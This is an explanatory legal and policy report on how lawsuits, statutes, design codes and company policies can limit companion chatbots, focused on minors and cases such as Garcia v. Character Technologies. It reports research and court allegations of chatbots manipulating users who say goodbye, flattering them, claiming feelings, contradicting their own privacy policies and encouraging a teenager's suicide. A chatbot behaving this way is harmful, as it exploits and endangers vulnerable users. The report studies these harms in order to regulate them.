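# Product liability, design codes and other legal routes for limiting what companion chatbots may do

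## What companion chatbots are and how law can limit what they do

A companion chatbot is an AI system that sustains a human-like, personal relationship with a user over many conversations. People use them as friends, romantic partners, confidants and substitute therapists. Like other current chatbots, a companion chatbot runs on a large language model, software that learns statistical patterns from large amounts of text and uses them to generate replies. After several teenagers died by suicide following long exchanges with chatbots, lawmakers, courts and regulators began to set behavioral limits, meaning rules on what a chatbot may say or do to a user. Most of these rules concern minors.

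### Dedicated apps and general assistants

Some companies openly sell companionship. Replika and Nomi offer a personal AI friend or partner, and Character.AI offers a large cast of characters to talk to. *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) explains that developers make such products by retraining a language model and giving it standing instructions, so that it keeps up one coherent persona that expresses affection and remembers personal details. Many add an avatar, a voice or unprompted messages, and some add romantic or sexual features.

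People mostly use general assistants such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini to look things up or get work done. But these assistants also write in the first person and hold long, friendly conversations, and a user who came for help with an essay may stay to talk about a breakup. It is therefore hard to draw a line between general assistants and companion chatbots, and *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by JCOTS, the commission that advises Virginia's legislature on technology, advises against drawing one. The study cites a 2025 survey of British teenagers in which 79% had used an AI companion, and ChatGPT was the one they preferred. It also cites the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that only 5% of people who sought emotional support from AI used a product marketed for companionship. The deaths were also among users of both kinds of product. Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, had been using Character.AI,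 and Adam Raine had been using ChatGPT.

However, the dedicated companion apps do seem to be worse than the general assistants. In one test that JCOTS describes, researchers posed as adolescents in crisis to 25 chatbots. The general assistants responded appropriately more than 80% of the time, compared with 22% for the companion apps. A law that covered only the companion apps would apply to the weakest performers but leave out most of the use, which is on general assistants.

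Whether a general assistant counts as a companion chatbot can depend on a few words in a statute. New York's companion law exempts tools "primarily designed and marketed for" efficiency, research or technical help, while California's exempts only systems "used only for" such purposes. Fraser and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT appears to fall under California's law and may or may not fall under New York's. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) describes technology companies trying to word state safety rules so that some of their key products are exempt. The evidence on use favors the broad definition, under which a general assistant counts as a companion chatbot whenever someone uses it as one.

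### How many people use them

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults from February 2026, found that about half of US adults use chatbots and roughly a quarter do so daily. Forty-four percent of adults use ChatGPT, and a tenth or fewer use Character.AI. In the same survey, 10% of adults said they use chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship, and these groups can overlap (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). The share using chatbots for emotional support is 20% among adults under 30 and 2% among those 65 and older (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

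Published figures for teenagers vary widely, probably in large part because the surveys asked different questions. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI*, from a survey in autumn 2025, found that 64% of Americans aged 13 to 17 use chatbots and 12% have sought emotional support or advice from one. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, reported in *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions*, also from 2025, that 72% had tried an AI companion at least once. That figure includes use for any reason, and only about a third of teenagers had used one for social interaction or relationships.

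Results in newer surveys also depend on wording. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), which asked children aged 9 to 17 about specific uses in March 2026, reports that 37% of those who use AI had discussed feelings or personal problems with it, or a little under a third of all children that age. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports a far higher figure from a survey of 5,500 students by the JED Foundation, a mental health group. Nearly two-thirds turn to chatbots for help with school and also for company or in moments of stress, loneliness or anxiety. That category is wide enough to include a 15-year-old who told NPR about repeatedly asking ChatGPT whether his grades would survive a chemistry test. Outside the United States, Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, and *Massive New Study Shows How Young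 People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33% had used AI as a companion. A cautious reading is that at least one American teenager in eight has turned to a chatbot for emotional support, and that looser definitions give a share of a third or more.

The most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13, but the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) found that 36% of American 9-year-olds had used one. Any limit that protects only minors depends on knowing which users are minors, and a stated minimum age does not establish that.

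### The behaviors in dispute

People disagree least about barring chatbots from sexual and romantic role-play with minors. Setzer died after a sustained romantic exchange with a Character.AI persona, and his mother brought the issue before a US court in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. The remaining disputes are about how a company should identify minors and how much it must do to stop them from getting around the block.

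Many people talk to chatbots about suicide. Fraser and colleagues calculate from OpenAI's figures that ChatGPT had more than a million suicide-related conversations a week when it had about 800 million users. JCOTS describes a study of chat logs from 19 people who said that long chatbot use had seriously harmed them. When these users disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm in 56% of cases and encouraged or facilitated it in almost 10%. The study included only people who reported harm, so these percentages do not describe ordinary users.

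Chatbots with companion personas also generate claims that they are human, or that they are conscious and in love. Legislators have mostly responded by requiring notices that the user is talking to a machine. Notices are cheap and may help some people, but as Fraser and colleagues point out, users can know that a chatbot is software and still become attached to it.

Flattery is harder to regulate because it is often pleasant and sometimes useful. Researchers call it sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to affirm the user's beliefs at the expense of accuracy. It arises partly from training methods that reward answers people like. In a 3,000-person experiment cited by JCOTS, participants who talked to a sycophantic AI reported less satisfaction with their real social interactions.

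Companion chatbots may pressure users to keep talking by ending replies with a teaser or another question, or by responding to a goodbye by expressing sadness or trying to make the user feel guilty. Researchers have measured the effects of these responses to goodbyes in experiments. The conversations also produce intimate data, which companies can use to train models or to tailor later conversations to a user's psychology. JCOTS cites research in which companion chatbots routinely contradicted their own privacy policies when users asked about them.

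We don't yet know how much harm these behaviors cause across the population. Students who use AI when in distress report worse mental health, but the JED Foundation's research head told NPR that the data cannot show which causes which. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* also mentions evidence of benefit, a Stanford study of young adults who used a companion chatbot, 3% of whom said it had temporarily stopped their suicidal thoughts. Removing features can also hurt users. Some reported a sense of loss when OpenAI toned down ChatGPT's emotional style. These findings are a reason to limit particular behaviors before considering a ban on the whole product.

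### Four routes to a limit

Injured users or bereaved families bring liability suits, which in the United States rely largely on product liability, the law that makes a maker or seller pay for injury caused by a defective product. The plaintiff may argue that the product had a design defect, a flaw in the plan that every unit shares, or that the company failed to warn of a danger it knew or should have known about. A judge rules on the law and, in most cases, a jury decides the facts, often years after the injury. A company that loses pays damages. Many cases settle first, and a settlement may include changes to the product.

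Legislatures and regulators can use design codes and statutes to set limits in advance. A design code is a set of legally backed standards that a service must build into its product before launch and maintain afterwards. The best-known model is the UK Children's Code, which has 15 standards for online services that children are likely to use. American states have preferred statutes aimed at chatbots, and 16 had passed one by the end of July 2026, according to JCOTS. California went further in September with SB 1119, which requires companies either to determine every user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). Australia's regulator can seek penalties of up to 49.9 million Australian dollars for breaches of the country's online safety code. California's earlier companion law, SB 243, gives injured people a private right of action,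 meaning they can sue for themselves, with damages of at least $1,000.

Consumer protection law is older and more general. It prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices in any industry, and it can cover dark patterns, which are designs that steer users into choices they would not otherwise make. A public enforcer, such as the US Federal Trade Commission or a state attorney general, usually decides whether to act, and can do so once a practice is on the market, without waiting for a child to be seriously harmed. A court can then impose penalties or order the company to change its design. Often the company agrees to a consent judgment, a settlement that becomes a court order, so the court can punish the company for breaking it. State enforcers are increasingly active against chatbot makers. On October 14, 2026, eight attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI.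 Bernard and Hendrix (2026) write in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that many of the allegations echo earlier claims against Meta.

Under self-regulation, the company decides what its chatbot may do. It can act fast and it knows its own product. Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chats in 2025, and OpenAI uses a model that estimates from behavior whether a user is under 18. Fraser and colleagues consider OpenAI's policies on emotional reliance more advanced than any statute they studied. But no outside body enforces these policies, and a company can reverse its own at any time. If a company makes a false promise, though, an enforcer can treat it as deception. New Mexico's attorney general won a $375 million verdict against Meta for misleading the public about the safety of its platforms.

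### Before and after harm

Law can control conduct after harm occurs, which lawyers call ex post control, or before it occurs, which they call ex ante control. Suppose a 14-year-old tells a chatbot she is going to bed, and it replies that it will be miserable without her and begs her not to log off.

Under ex post control, the message has legal consequences only if the girl suffers an injury that a court will recognize, such as months of lost sleep that end in self-harm. Her parents must then find a lawyer and prove both that the design was defective and that it caused the injury, which the company will blame on trouble at school or an existing illness. If they win, the company pays damages and its competitors notice.

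Under ex ante control, a rule in force before any harm occurs forbids messages that discourage a minor from leaving the conversation, and the company must design its chatbot to comply. A regulator can check by opening a test account with a child's age and saying goodbye to the chatbot. Sending such a message breaches the rule even if the minor ignores it and logs off.

The ex ante rule looks better in this example partly because begging is easy to foresee. Someone still has to decide when writing the rule whether "See you tomorrow!" counts, and the company has to know that the user is 14. The rule also won't cover behavior that nobody predicted. A court looks at what actually happened, and a lawsuit can bring internal documents to light. JCOTS notes that hard data on the safety of social media emerged gradually through whistleblowers, journalists and lawsuits. But a lawsuit has to wait until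 someone gets hurt, and small harms to many children may never reach a court.

In practice the two kinds of control overlap. A company that expects to be sued may change its product's design beforehand, and OpenAI and Character.AI both tightened their safety policies while lawsuits were pending. A consumer protection case begins after the company has started the practice, but the order that ends the case governs the product from then on.

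Stopping the begging starts with turning "manipulative" into a rule that an outsider can check. The next step is to see what American law already covers through defect suits and consumer protection cases, and then what the UK's code and the newer statutes in the United States and Australia add. American rules and lawsuits must also get past the First Amendment's protection of speech and Section 230, the 1996 law that shields online services from being treated as the publisher of content supplied by someone else. The European Union has its own rules on defects, manipulation and data. Company policies are best judged after all of these, because their value depends heavily on what the law can do when a company abandons them. The last step is to choose a route, or a combination of routes, for the behavior in question.

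## Turning a harmful behavior into a rule that can be checked

A statute that banned "manipulative" chatbots without defining the term would be hard to obey and enforce, because engineers would not know what to change, and a company and a regulator could disagree about whether a conversation broke the law. Whatever the legal route, someone has to describe the behavior precisely enough that two people testing the same chatbot would usually reach the same answer. Pressuring users to stay when they say goodbye is a useful test case, because researchers have measured how common it is and how well it works.

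### What happens when users say goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found farewell phrases in roughly 12% to 23% of chatbot conversations, depending on the dataset. To test how companion apps respond to farewells, the researchers had a language model play the user on six popular apps. It chatted for four exchanges, then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now." The researchers collected 200 replies per app and classified each by hand.

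On five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies were emotionally manipulative by the researchers' definition. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz, with Character.AI at 26.5% and Replika at 31%. The sixth app, a wellness product called Flourish, produced no such replies, so a company can evidently build a companion chatbot that lets users leave without manipulating them.

The researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics and tested five of them in an experiment. 1,161 US adults chatted for 15 minutes with a chatbot built for the study and then sent it a farewell. The chatbot replied with either a neutral goodbye or one of the five tactics, chosen at random, and participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

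| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average time participants stayed |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | – | 16 seconds |
| Suggesting that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 seconds |
| Implying that leaving hurts the chatbot | 21% | 42 seconds |
| Pressing the user to answer a question | 20% | 55 seconds |
| Hinting at something the user will miss | 16% | 98 seconds |
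| Restraining the user, as in "No, you're not going" | 13% | 63 seconds |
| Ignoring the goodbye | 3% | not tested |

(The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies combined tactics.)

Participants were randomly assigned a reply, so the experiment shows that the replies caused people to stay. Those who got the hint at something missed ("before you go, I want to say one more thing") stayed about six times as long as those who got a neutral goodbye. The paper's headline figure of up to 14 times is closer to the increase in messages sent. Curiosity and anger explained the effect better than enjoyment did, and in a sample of 250 conversations that continued, three-quarters of the participants said again that they wanted to leave.

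However, an extra minute of chatting is not an injury. The participants were paid adults in a single session with an unfamiliar chatbot, so we can't learn from the experiment how months of such goodbyes affect a 14-year-old.

In a further experiment, De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 adults a farewell exchange from a fictional app. Clingy and coercive replies made people want to quit the app and warn others about it. Replies hinting that the user would miss something by leaving had neither effect, although people rated them as more manipulative than a neutral reply. A regulator that relied on complaints would therefore receive the fewest about the most effective tactic.

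*Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) reports similar behavior in a largely different set of apps. In November 2025, the team told chatbots on Replika, Nomi, Linky, Paradot and HiWaifu that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Most of the replies expressed sadness or asked for a reason, and Nomi's included "I value our friendship and would miss you deeply." One message per app is too few to estimate how often this happens, but it shows that a new user can encounter the behavior without provoking it. The team also counted 276 dark patterns across the five apps, many of them meant to sell subscriptions. Two researchers annotated each app separately and disagreed on about 6% of items on average, but on 12% in an open-ended category for anything else that seemed manipulative. A legal definition that relied on the word "manipulative" would lead to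 similar disagreements.

### Whether heavy use harms people

The case for limiting these tactics would be stronger if more time with a companion chatbot clearly made people worse off, but the evidence is mixed. The best experiments show attachment more readily than harm.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these trials. The researchers adjusted a language model's internal workings to produce five versions, from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship, and randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to chat with one of them every weekday for four weeks. People who got the relationship-seeking versions reported more sadness when conversations ended, by about 6 points on a 100-point scale, and more interest in future AI companionship. The researchers estimate that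 for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one, one additional person came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. They found no discernible benefit or harm to emotional or social health.

People in that trial became most attached to the moderately warm versions of the chatbot, and the most effusive version put people off. A rule that banned only extravagant displays of emotion would miss the moderately warm versions.

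Smaller trials are no more alarming. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 adults to ten minutes a day of either Replika or word games for 21 days and found no overall difference in social health or relationships. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that, four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) also provides evidence of benefit.

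The worrying results come mostly from studies of heavy use that didn't control how much people used the chatbot. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a joint MIT and OpenAI study in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Those who talked longer ended up lonelier, depended more on the chatbot and socialized less, even after the researchers adjusted for each person's starting levels. But the researchers randomized only the type of voice or text and the topic of conversation. Participants chose how long to talk, and someone whose month was going badly may have talked more for that reason. The study also had no group that went without a chatbot.

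Studies that follow people for a year also have trouble separating cause from effect. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about 12 months later. People who had kept up intense use reported lower well-being, and less in-person time with others accounted for most of the link. The estimated effects were small. Because the follow-up survey measured chatbot use, in-person contact and well-being at the same time, it can't show whether using the chatbot reduced contact with friends or losing touch with friends led people to use the chatbot.

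In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) tested whether chatbot use predicts later loneliness and whether loneliness predicts later chatbot use. They surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four countries four times over a year (Association for Psychological Science, *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*). When they measured loneliness with a single question, more chatbot use predicted more loneliness later. When they used a broader measure of social connection, chatbot use did not predict feeling less connected later, but people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more.

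Averages can also hide a small group who do badly. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 334 Reddit entries in which people described their own addictive use. The main problem was absorption in role-played stories in 125 entries, emotional attachment to a chatbot as a companion in 86, and an endless pursuit of questions in 13. Some people described repeatedly deleting and reinstalling the app. People who post about addiction are not a representative sample of users, so the counts don't show how common it is or what caused it. They do suggest that limits on simulated affection would leave out many people with a problem, because those absorbed in role-play mostly described being hooked by the fiction.

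This research supports limiting the pressure chatbots put on users who say goodbye, mainly because that pressure keeps people in conversations they have tried to end. It does not yet support the claim that the pressure makes the average user lonely or ill. All the trials studied adults, and JCOTS describes the scientific evidence on minors as limited.

### Four ways to write the limit

A drafter who wants to stop a harmful behavior, such as a companion chatbot pressuring minors who say goodbye, can ban an output, ban a feature, require a process or require a result.

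A ban on an output might read, "When a minor says goodbye, the chatbot must not express hurt, ask the user to justify leaving, or hint at something the user will miss." Compliance is easy to check with a test account or a chat log, and the ban covers a message begging the user to stay even if the company never intended one. But a push notification an hour later saying that the character feels lonely would be legal. The ban also makes no allowance for rare failures, which are hard to rule out because language models generate text by probability. If a chatbot received a million goodbyes a day and failed on one in 10,000, the company would break the law 100 times a day. The drafter also needs an exception for emergencies, because a suicidal teenager's "goodbye" is a reason for the chatbot to keep talking.

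To ban a feature, the law could say, "The service must not include any function or instruction whose purpose is to delay a minor's exit." That would cover a standing instruction to keep users talking, a reward for staying, or an exit button hidden in a menu. New York lists twelve banned features. An auditor can look for such features in the code and the instructions, and removing one fixes the problem for every user at once. But the rule would miss begging that nobody designed, which a model may have picked up from the fiction and chat logs in its training data. De Freitas and colleagues saw only the apps' replies, so their audit can't show which companies had planned them.

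A process rule governs what the company does before and after release: "Before launch and after every major update, the company must test how the chatbot responds to goodbyes, record the findings and correct any pressure on minors." California's audits are an example. A process rule can catch tactics that legislators have never heard of, and it creates records that a court can use later. However, a company can complete every step and still release a chatbot that begs users not to leave, because an auditor who checks only the procedure will find no violation.

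The last option is to cap the measured failure rate: "In an independent test, fewer than 1% of replies to a minor's goodbye may use any of the six listed tactics." All five of the apps that manipulated users in the 2025 audit would have failed this test by a wide margin. The rule gives engineers a clear target and tolerates an occasional stray reply, whatever its cause. Classifying the replies also seems workable, since the two people who coded them in that audit agreed almost perfectly.

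If a chatbot passes *n* trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that its true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Flourish had no failures in 200 goodbyes, so its true rate could still be as high as 1.5%. A company would need about 300 replies in a row without a failure to show, with the same confidence, that its chatbot's rate was below 1%.

A rule that limits a chatbot's measured failure rate can still miss harmful behavior. A company can train its chatbot to behave well on the phrases that testers use. A test with new accounts and short chats may miss what the chatbot does after six months of intimate conversation, and a low average could hide failures that fall mostly on the most attached users. A child who encounters one of the permitted failures also has no grounds for complaint under the rule.

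For goodbyes, the most sensible rule would probably ban features that companies build on purpose and set a maximum failure rate for generated text. A flat ban on an output makes more sense where even one failure is unacceptable, as with sexual role-play with a child.

### Design features and generated text

JCOTS advises Virginia's legislators to target design features rather than content. It links the emotional risks to features shared by all kinds of chatbots, such as flattery, human-like presentation and tactics that prolong conversations. A rule about those features can apply whatever the user is discussing.

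Existing content rules also fit chatbots badly. Tech Policy Press's *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots* (2025) notes that more than 20 US states require age checks for pornography, mostly on sites where it makes up a substantial portion of the material, typically a third or more. A chatbot produces each reply on the spot, so it has no stock of material in which to measure that portion.

Some of JCOTS's recommendations are plainly about design, such as a break reminder every two hours and a usage summary. But JCOTS also recommends default models that limit flattery, avoid simulated empathy and don't engage in romance, and these defaults restrict what the chatbot says. Its proposal for a "friction-free exit" involves both, since leaving can be hard because the exit button is hidden or because the chatbot pleads with the user to stay.

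Emotional appeals written into a chatbot's interface can be hard to distinguish from those the model generates. In 2025 Character.AI's delete-account screen warned users that they would lose "the love that we shared," as Shen and colleagues record. That text was a fixed part of the interface, whereas Nomi's plea to the departing researchers was generated in the conversation. A user might feel much the same on reading either, but an engineer can delete the fixed warning in a minute, while preventing the generated plea takes retraining, new instructions or a filter. Rauh and colleagues tried to sort 171 instances of human-like presentation by origin. They traced 67 to the interface and 84 to generated text, and couldn't determine the origin of the other 20.

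In practice, a proposed rule is mostly about design if a company can comply by changing a setting, an instruction or a training goal for all conversations, and mostly about content if the company has to judge what each sentence means. Drafters can often move a rule toward design. For example, the goodbye rule could require the chatbot to answer a minor's goodbye with a standard closing message and send nothing more until the user returns, except in an emergency, instead of forbidding hurtful or tempting words. An inspector could check that without deciding what counts as guilt-tripping, but the goodbye would be stiffer, and the chatbot would still have to recognize a farewell and an emergency. In the United States, the choice between design and content also affects whether a rule survives in court.

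### Finding out who is a minor

Limits for minors depend on age assurance, which means any method of estimating or verifying a user's age. The simplest method is to ask for a date of birth. This has almost no effect on privacy, but a child can type in a false year.

A company can instead estimate age, either from a face scan or from the way someone uses the service. Estimating from behavior spares users any paperwork, but it requires analyzing both adults' and children's conversations, which may be intimate. Checking an identity document is usually the most reliable method if the document belongs to the person presenting it. It is also the most intrusive, because it can link a legal name to a record of someone's loneliness or sexual fantasies, which a thief could use for blackmail. Some adults also have no suitable document.

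JCOTS describes these methods but gives no error rate for any of them. A single accuracy figure would be of little use anyway, because a system can mistake a minor for an adult or an adult for a minor, and the total harm from each kind of mistake depends on how many users are minors. Estimates are also least reliable near the cutoff, because a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old may look and write alike.

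A hypothetical service has one million users, 10% of them minors, and its system correctly classifies 90% of minors and 90% of adults.

| | Classified as minors | Classified as adults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual minors | 90,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Actual adults | 90,000 | 810,000 | 900,000 |
| Total | 180,000 | 820,000 | 1,000,000 |

The system misses 10,000 minors, who get the adult version. It also gives 90,000 adults the version for minors, so half of the people it classifies as minors are adults. If only 1% of users were minors, the same system would correctly identify 9,000 minors and misclassify 99,000 adults.

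The company can tune the system to classify more users as minors. If it then catches 98% of minors but classifies only 75% of adults correctly, the number of missed minors in the original example falls to 2,000 and the number of misclassified adults rises to 225,000. Many companies would let those adults appeal by showing identification, which would bring back the loss of privacy. The missed minors would never have to show identification, because the system would already have classified them as adults.

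Some minors will avoid the check. Tech Policy Press reports that after Louisiana and other states required age checks for pornography, some users disguised their location and others moved to sites that ignored the law. A teenager who finds the restricted chatbot dull could switch to a foreign service or run a freely available model without safeguards on a home computer.

How much these errors matter depends on the limit. An adult who wrongly loses access to romantic role-play loses something they may have paid for and care about, while one who wrongly gets a polite goodbye loses almost nothing. It therefore makes sense to apply a limit to everyone when adults lose little by it, as JCOTS recommends for the friction-free exit, and to keep age checks for limits that would take away something adults value.

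## Suing over a defective design in the United States

A person harmed by a chatbot can sue even if no statute mentions chatbots. Product liability in the United States is mostly state law, which judges developed over decades of cases about cars, tools and medicines. A plaintiff must show that the chatbot is a product, that it was defective, that the defect caused the injury, and that the company being sued is among those liable. The May 2025 ruling in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the suit over Sewell Setzer's death, touches on all four points.

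### What happened to Sewell Setzer

Judge Anne Conway's 2025 order in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, set out the facts as Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, alleged them, and no jury ever tested this account. The company had asked the judge to dismiss the case, and at that stage a judge has to assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true.

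Setzer downloaded Character.AI in April 2023, when he was 14 and the app was rated for ages 12 and up. He talked mostly to chatbots imitating *Game of Thrones* characters, especially Daenerys Targaryen, and some of the conversations were romantic or sexual. Within a couple of months he was spending more time alone in his room and had quit his school basketball team. He wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without the Daenerys chatbot. He began paying $9.99 a month for the premium version. His parents took him to a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and, not knowing about the app, blamed social media.

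On February 23, 2024, his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it and wrote to the Daenerys character that he could "come home" to her right then. The character urged him to do so. He died by suicide within about an hour.

### Whether a chatbot is a product

The first legal question matters because strict liability applies to products. Under this rule, the plaintiff has to prove only that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, not that the maker was careless. Someone injured by a service, such as a haircut or a tax consultation, normally has to prove negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care.

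Judges often rely on the Restatements, summaries of state law by the American Law Institute, a group of judges, lawyers and scholars. The second Restatement gives examples of products (a car, a water heater, a chair) but doesn't define the word. The third defines a product as tangible property but also allows for other things, such as electricity, if companies distribute them in a similar way. This leaves it unclear whether software is a product.

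Companies can cite a line of cases in which courts declined to treat ideas, words and images as products, including suits that blamed violence on video games and *Dungeons & Dragons*. OpenAI's court filings call ChatGPT a "software based service," according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). On the other side, SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* argues that social media companies mass-produce one platform for billions of people rather than giving each an individual, human service. This argument is harder to apply to chatbots, because each user gets individual replies. But the same model generates all of them, so a flaw in its training can reach every user.

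Conway held that Character.AI was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, but not so far as they arose from ideas or expressions within it. She treated the claims as concerning a product where they were about the app's failure to confirm users' ages, its lack of a way to report problems or a setting to exclude indecent content, and the programming of characters to use human mannerisms. She drew partly on a Florida case against Lyft, in which the plaintiff claimed that the company's app had distracted a driver and caused a crash. A court could treat that app as a product because the complaint did not concern any idea the app expressed.

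This distinction is close to the one between design and content that drafters of chatbot rules face, and it is blurred in the same places. Garcia complained that characters stuttered and typed "Uhm" to seem human, which is a design choice that users encounter only as words. Conway reasoned that even if the conversations themselves had harmed Setzer, they were possible only because of the alleged design defects. A company could object that this reasoning turns almost any harmful sentence into a design defect, since every sentence a chatbot produces depends on some design choice.

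Conway, a federal trial judge, applied Florida law to untested allegations, and her decision binds no other court. The title of the law firm Morrison Foerster's analysis, *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, therefore overstates the ruling. Even if a chatbot is a product, a free speech or Section 230 defense can still defeat the claim. On free speech, Conway said only that she was not prepared to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that stage.

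### Two tests for a defective design

Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product fails to perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in an intended or foreseeable way. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that Adam Raine's parents rely on this test in their suit over ChatGPT. The test helps a plaintiff who has a shocking chat log, because jurors need no engineering knowledge to decide that a homework helper should not coach a child toward suicide. It works less well for subtler behavior, because ordinary people may have no settled expectation of how much a chatbot should flatter them, and a company can argue that everyone knows chatbots are agreeable and often wrong. California courts allow the test only when jurors can judge a product's safety from everyday experience.

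The risk-utility test compares the dangers of a design with its benefits. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a case about a construction vehicle, California's Supreme Court told juries to consider how serious and how likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what drawbacks it would have had for the product and its users. In California, once the plaintiff proves that the design caused the injury, the burden shifts to the company to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

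Many other states follow the third Restatement, which requires the plaintiff to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the risk. Florida's Supreme Court declined to require this in 2015, so Garcia could have won there on consumer expectations alone. In practice, a plaintiff almost always wants to show the jury an alternative, which can be a competitor's product. In a case about a chatbot that pressures users who say goodbye, the plaintiff could point to Flourish, the wellness app that did not do this when researchers tested it. The defendant would reply that a wellness app and a role-play app serve different purposes.

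#### A worked example

Suppose users start a million conversations about suicide with a chatbot each year, and the chatbot is allowed to continue all of them. The plaintiff argues that the chatbot should have displayed a crisis line and ended each conversation. The company answers that some people would feel abandoned at the worst possible moment. An expert suggests a third design, in which the chatbot refuses to discuss methods but keeps talking while a trained person joins the conversation. The figures in this example are invented and count each serious injury or death as a $10 million loss.

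| Change to the existing design | Serious injuries prevented per year | Serious injuries caused per year | Running costs and lost usefulness | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End the conversation | 20 | 5 | $5 million | $145 million |
| Refuse to discuss methods and bring in a person | 25 | 1 | $20 million | $220 million |

The first change prevents 15 more injuries than it causes, a benefit worth $150 million, minus $5 million in costs. On these figures a jury would probably find the existing design defective, and it would not matter that the plaintiff had proposed the second-best alternative. But the answer depends heavily on how many people the cutoff hurts. If it caused 20 serious injuries a year instead of 5, it would cause as many as it prevented, and the company would be right to leave it out.

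Real juries don't fill in a table or put a price on a life, but they weigh the same considerations, and nobody has reliable figures for most of them. Some users say that a chatbot has helped them through suicidal thoughts, so a cutoff may also do some harm. This uncertainty hurts the company in California, where it has to justify its design, but hurts the family in states where the plaintiff must prove that an alternative would have been safer.

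Feasibility may be easier to prove than the balance of harm. Raine's parents allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content while the conversations continued. If so, the company could already detect the danger, and the dispute is over what the chatbot should have done next.

### Warnings and ordinary negligence

A product with an acceptable design can still need a warning. To win a failure-to-warn claim, a plaintiff has to show that the company knew or should have known of a danger that users would not recognize, that it gave no adequate warning, and that a warning would have prevented the injury. Under Florida law, a plaintiff who never read the product's warnings, or who already knew of the risk, loses on the last point.

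Character Technologies' founders argued that Garcia had not shown that she usually monitored her son's technology or read warnings. Conway knew of no authority requiring a plaintiff to plead such a history. At that stage, it was enough for Garcia to say that she would have kept Setzer off the app had she known of its dangers. At trial she would have had to convince a jury of that, and the defense would have asked whether a one-sentence warning on a download page would have changed anything.

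A negligence claim concerns the company's conduct. A plaintiff can argue that the company skipped safety tests, ignored staff who raised concerns, or released a model too early. The claim does not depend on whether the chatbot is a product, so it is a useful fallback. In Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), the plaintiff's lawyers hedge by alleging defective design and failure to warn under both strict liability and negligence. They add a claim for negligent undertaking, which applies when a company takes on a protective task and does it carelessly.

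But negligence requires a duty of care, and American courts have been reluctant to impose a duty to prevent someone else's suicide. Florida recognizes such a duty when the defendant has taken custody of the person, as a psychiatric hospital does. Conway found no authority for extending that rule to a company that merely controls an app. She found a duty on other grounds, because Florida also imposes one on anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk that they can control. Garcia had alleged in detail that the defendants knew of the risks before they released the app.

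A company can hardly claim that a harm was unforeseeable if its own research described the risk, but foreseeability will be harder to establish when the harm depends on a particular user's intentions, which the company may know nothing about. In a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

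### Proving that the chatbot caused a suicide

Causation is probably the hardest part of these cases. The plaintiff first has to show that the defect in fact caused the injury. Many courts ask whether the injury would have happened without the defect, while California asks whether the defect was a substantial factor. The plaintiff then has to show that the connection is close enough to justify liability. Courts traditionally treated suicide as the person's own independent act, which broke the chain of causation. There have always been exceptions, and judges are now more willing to ask whether the death was foreseeable.

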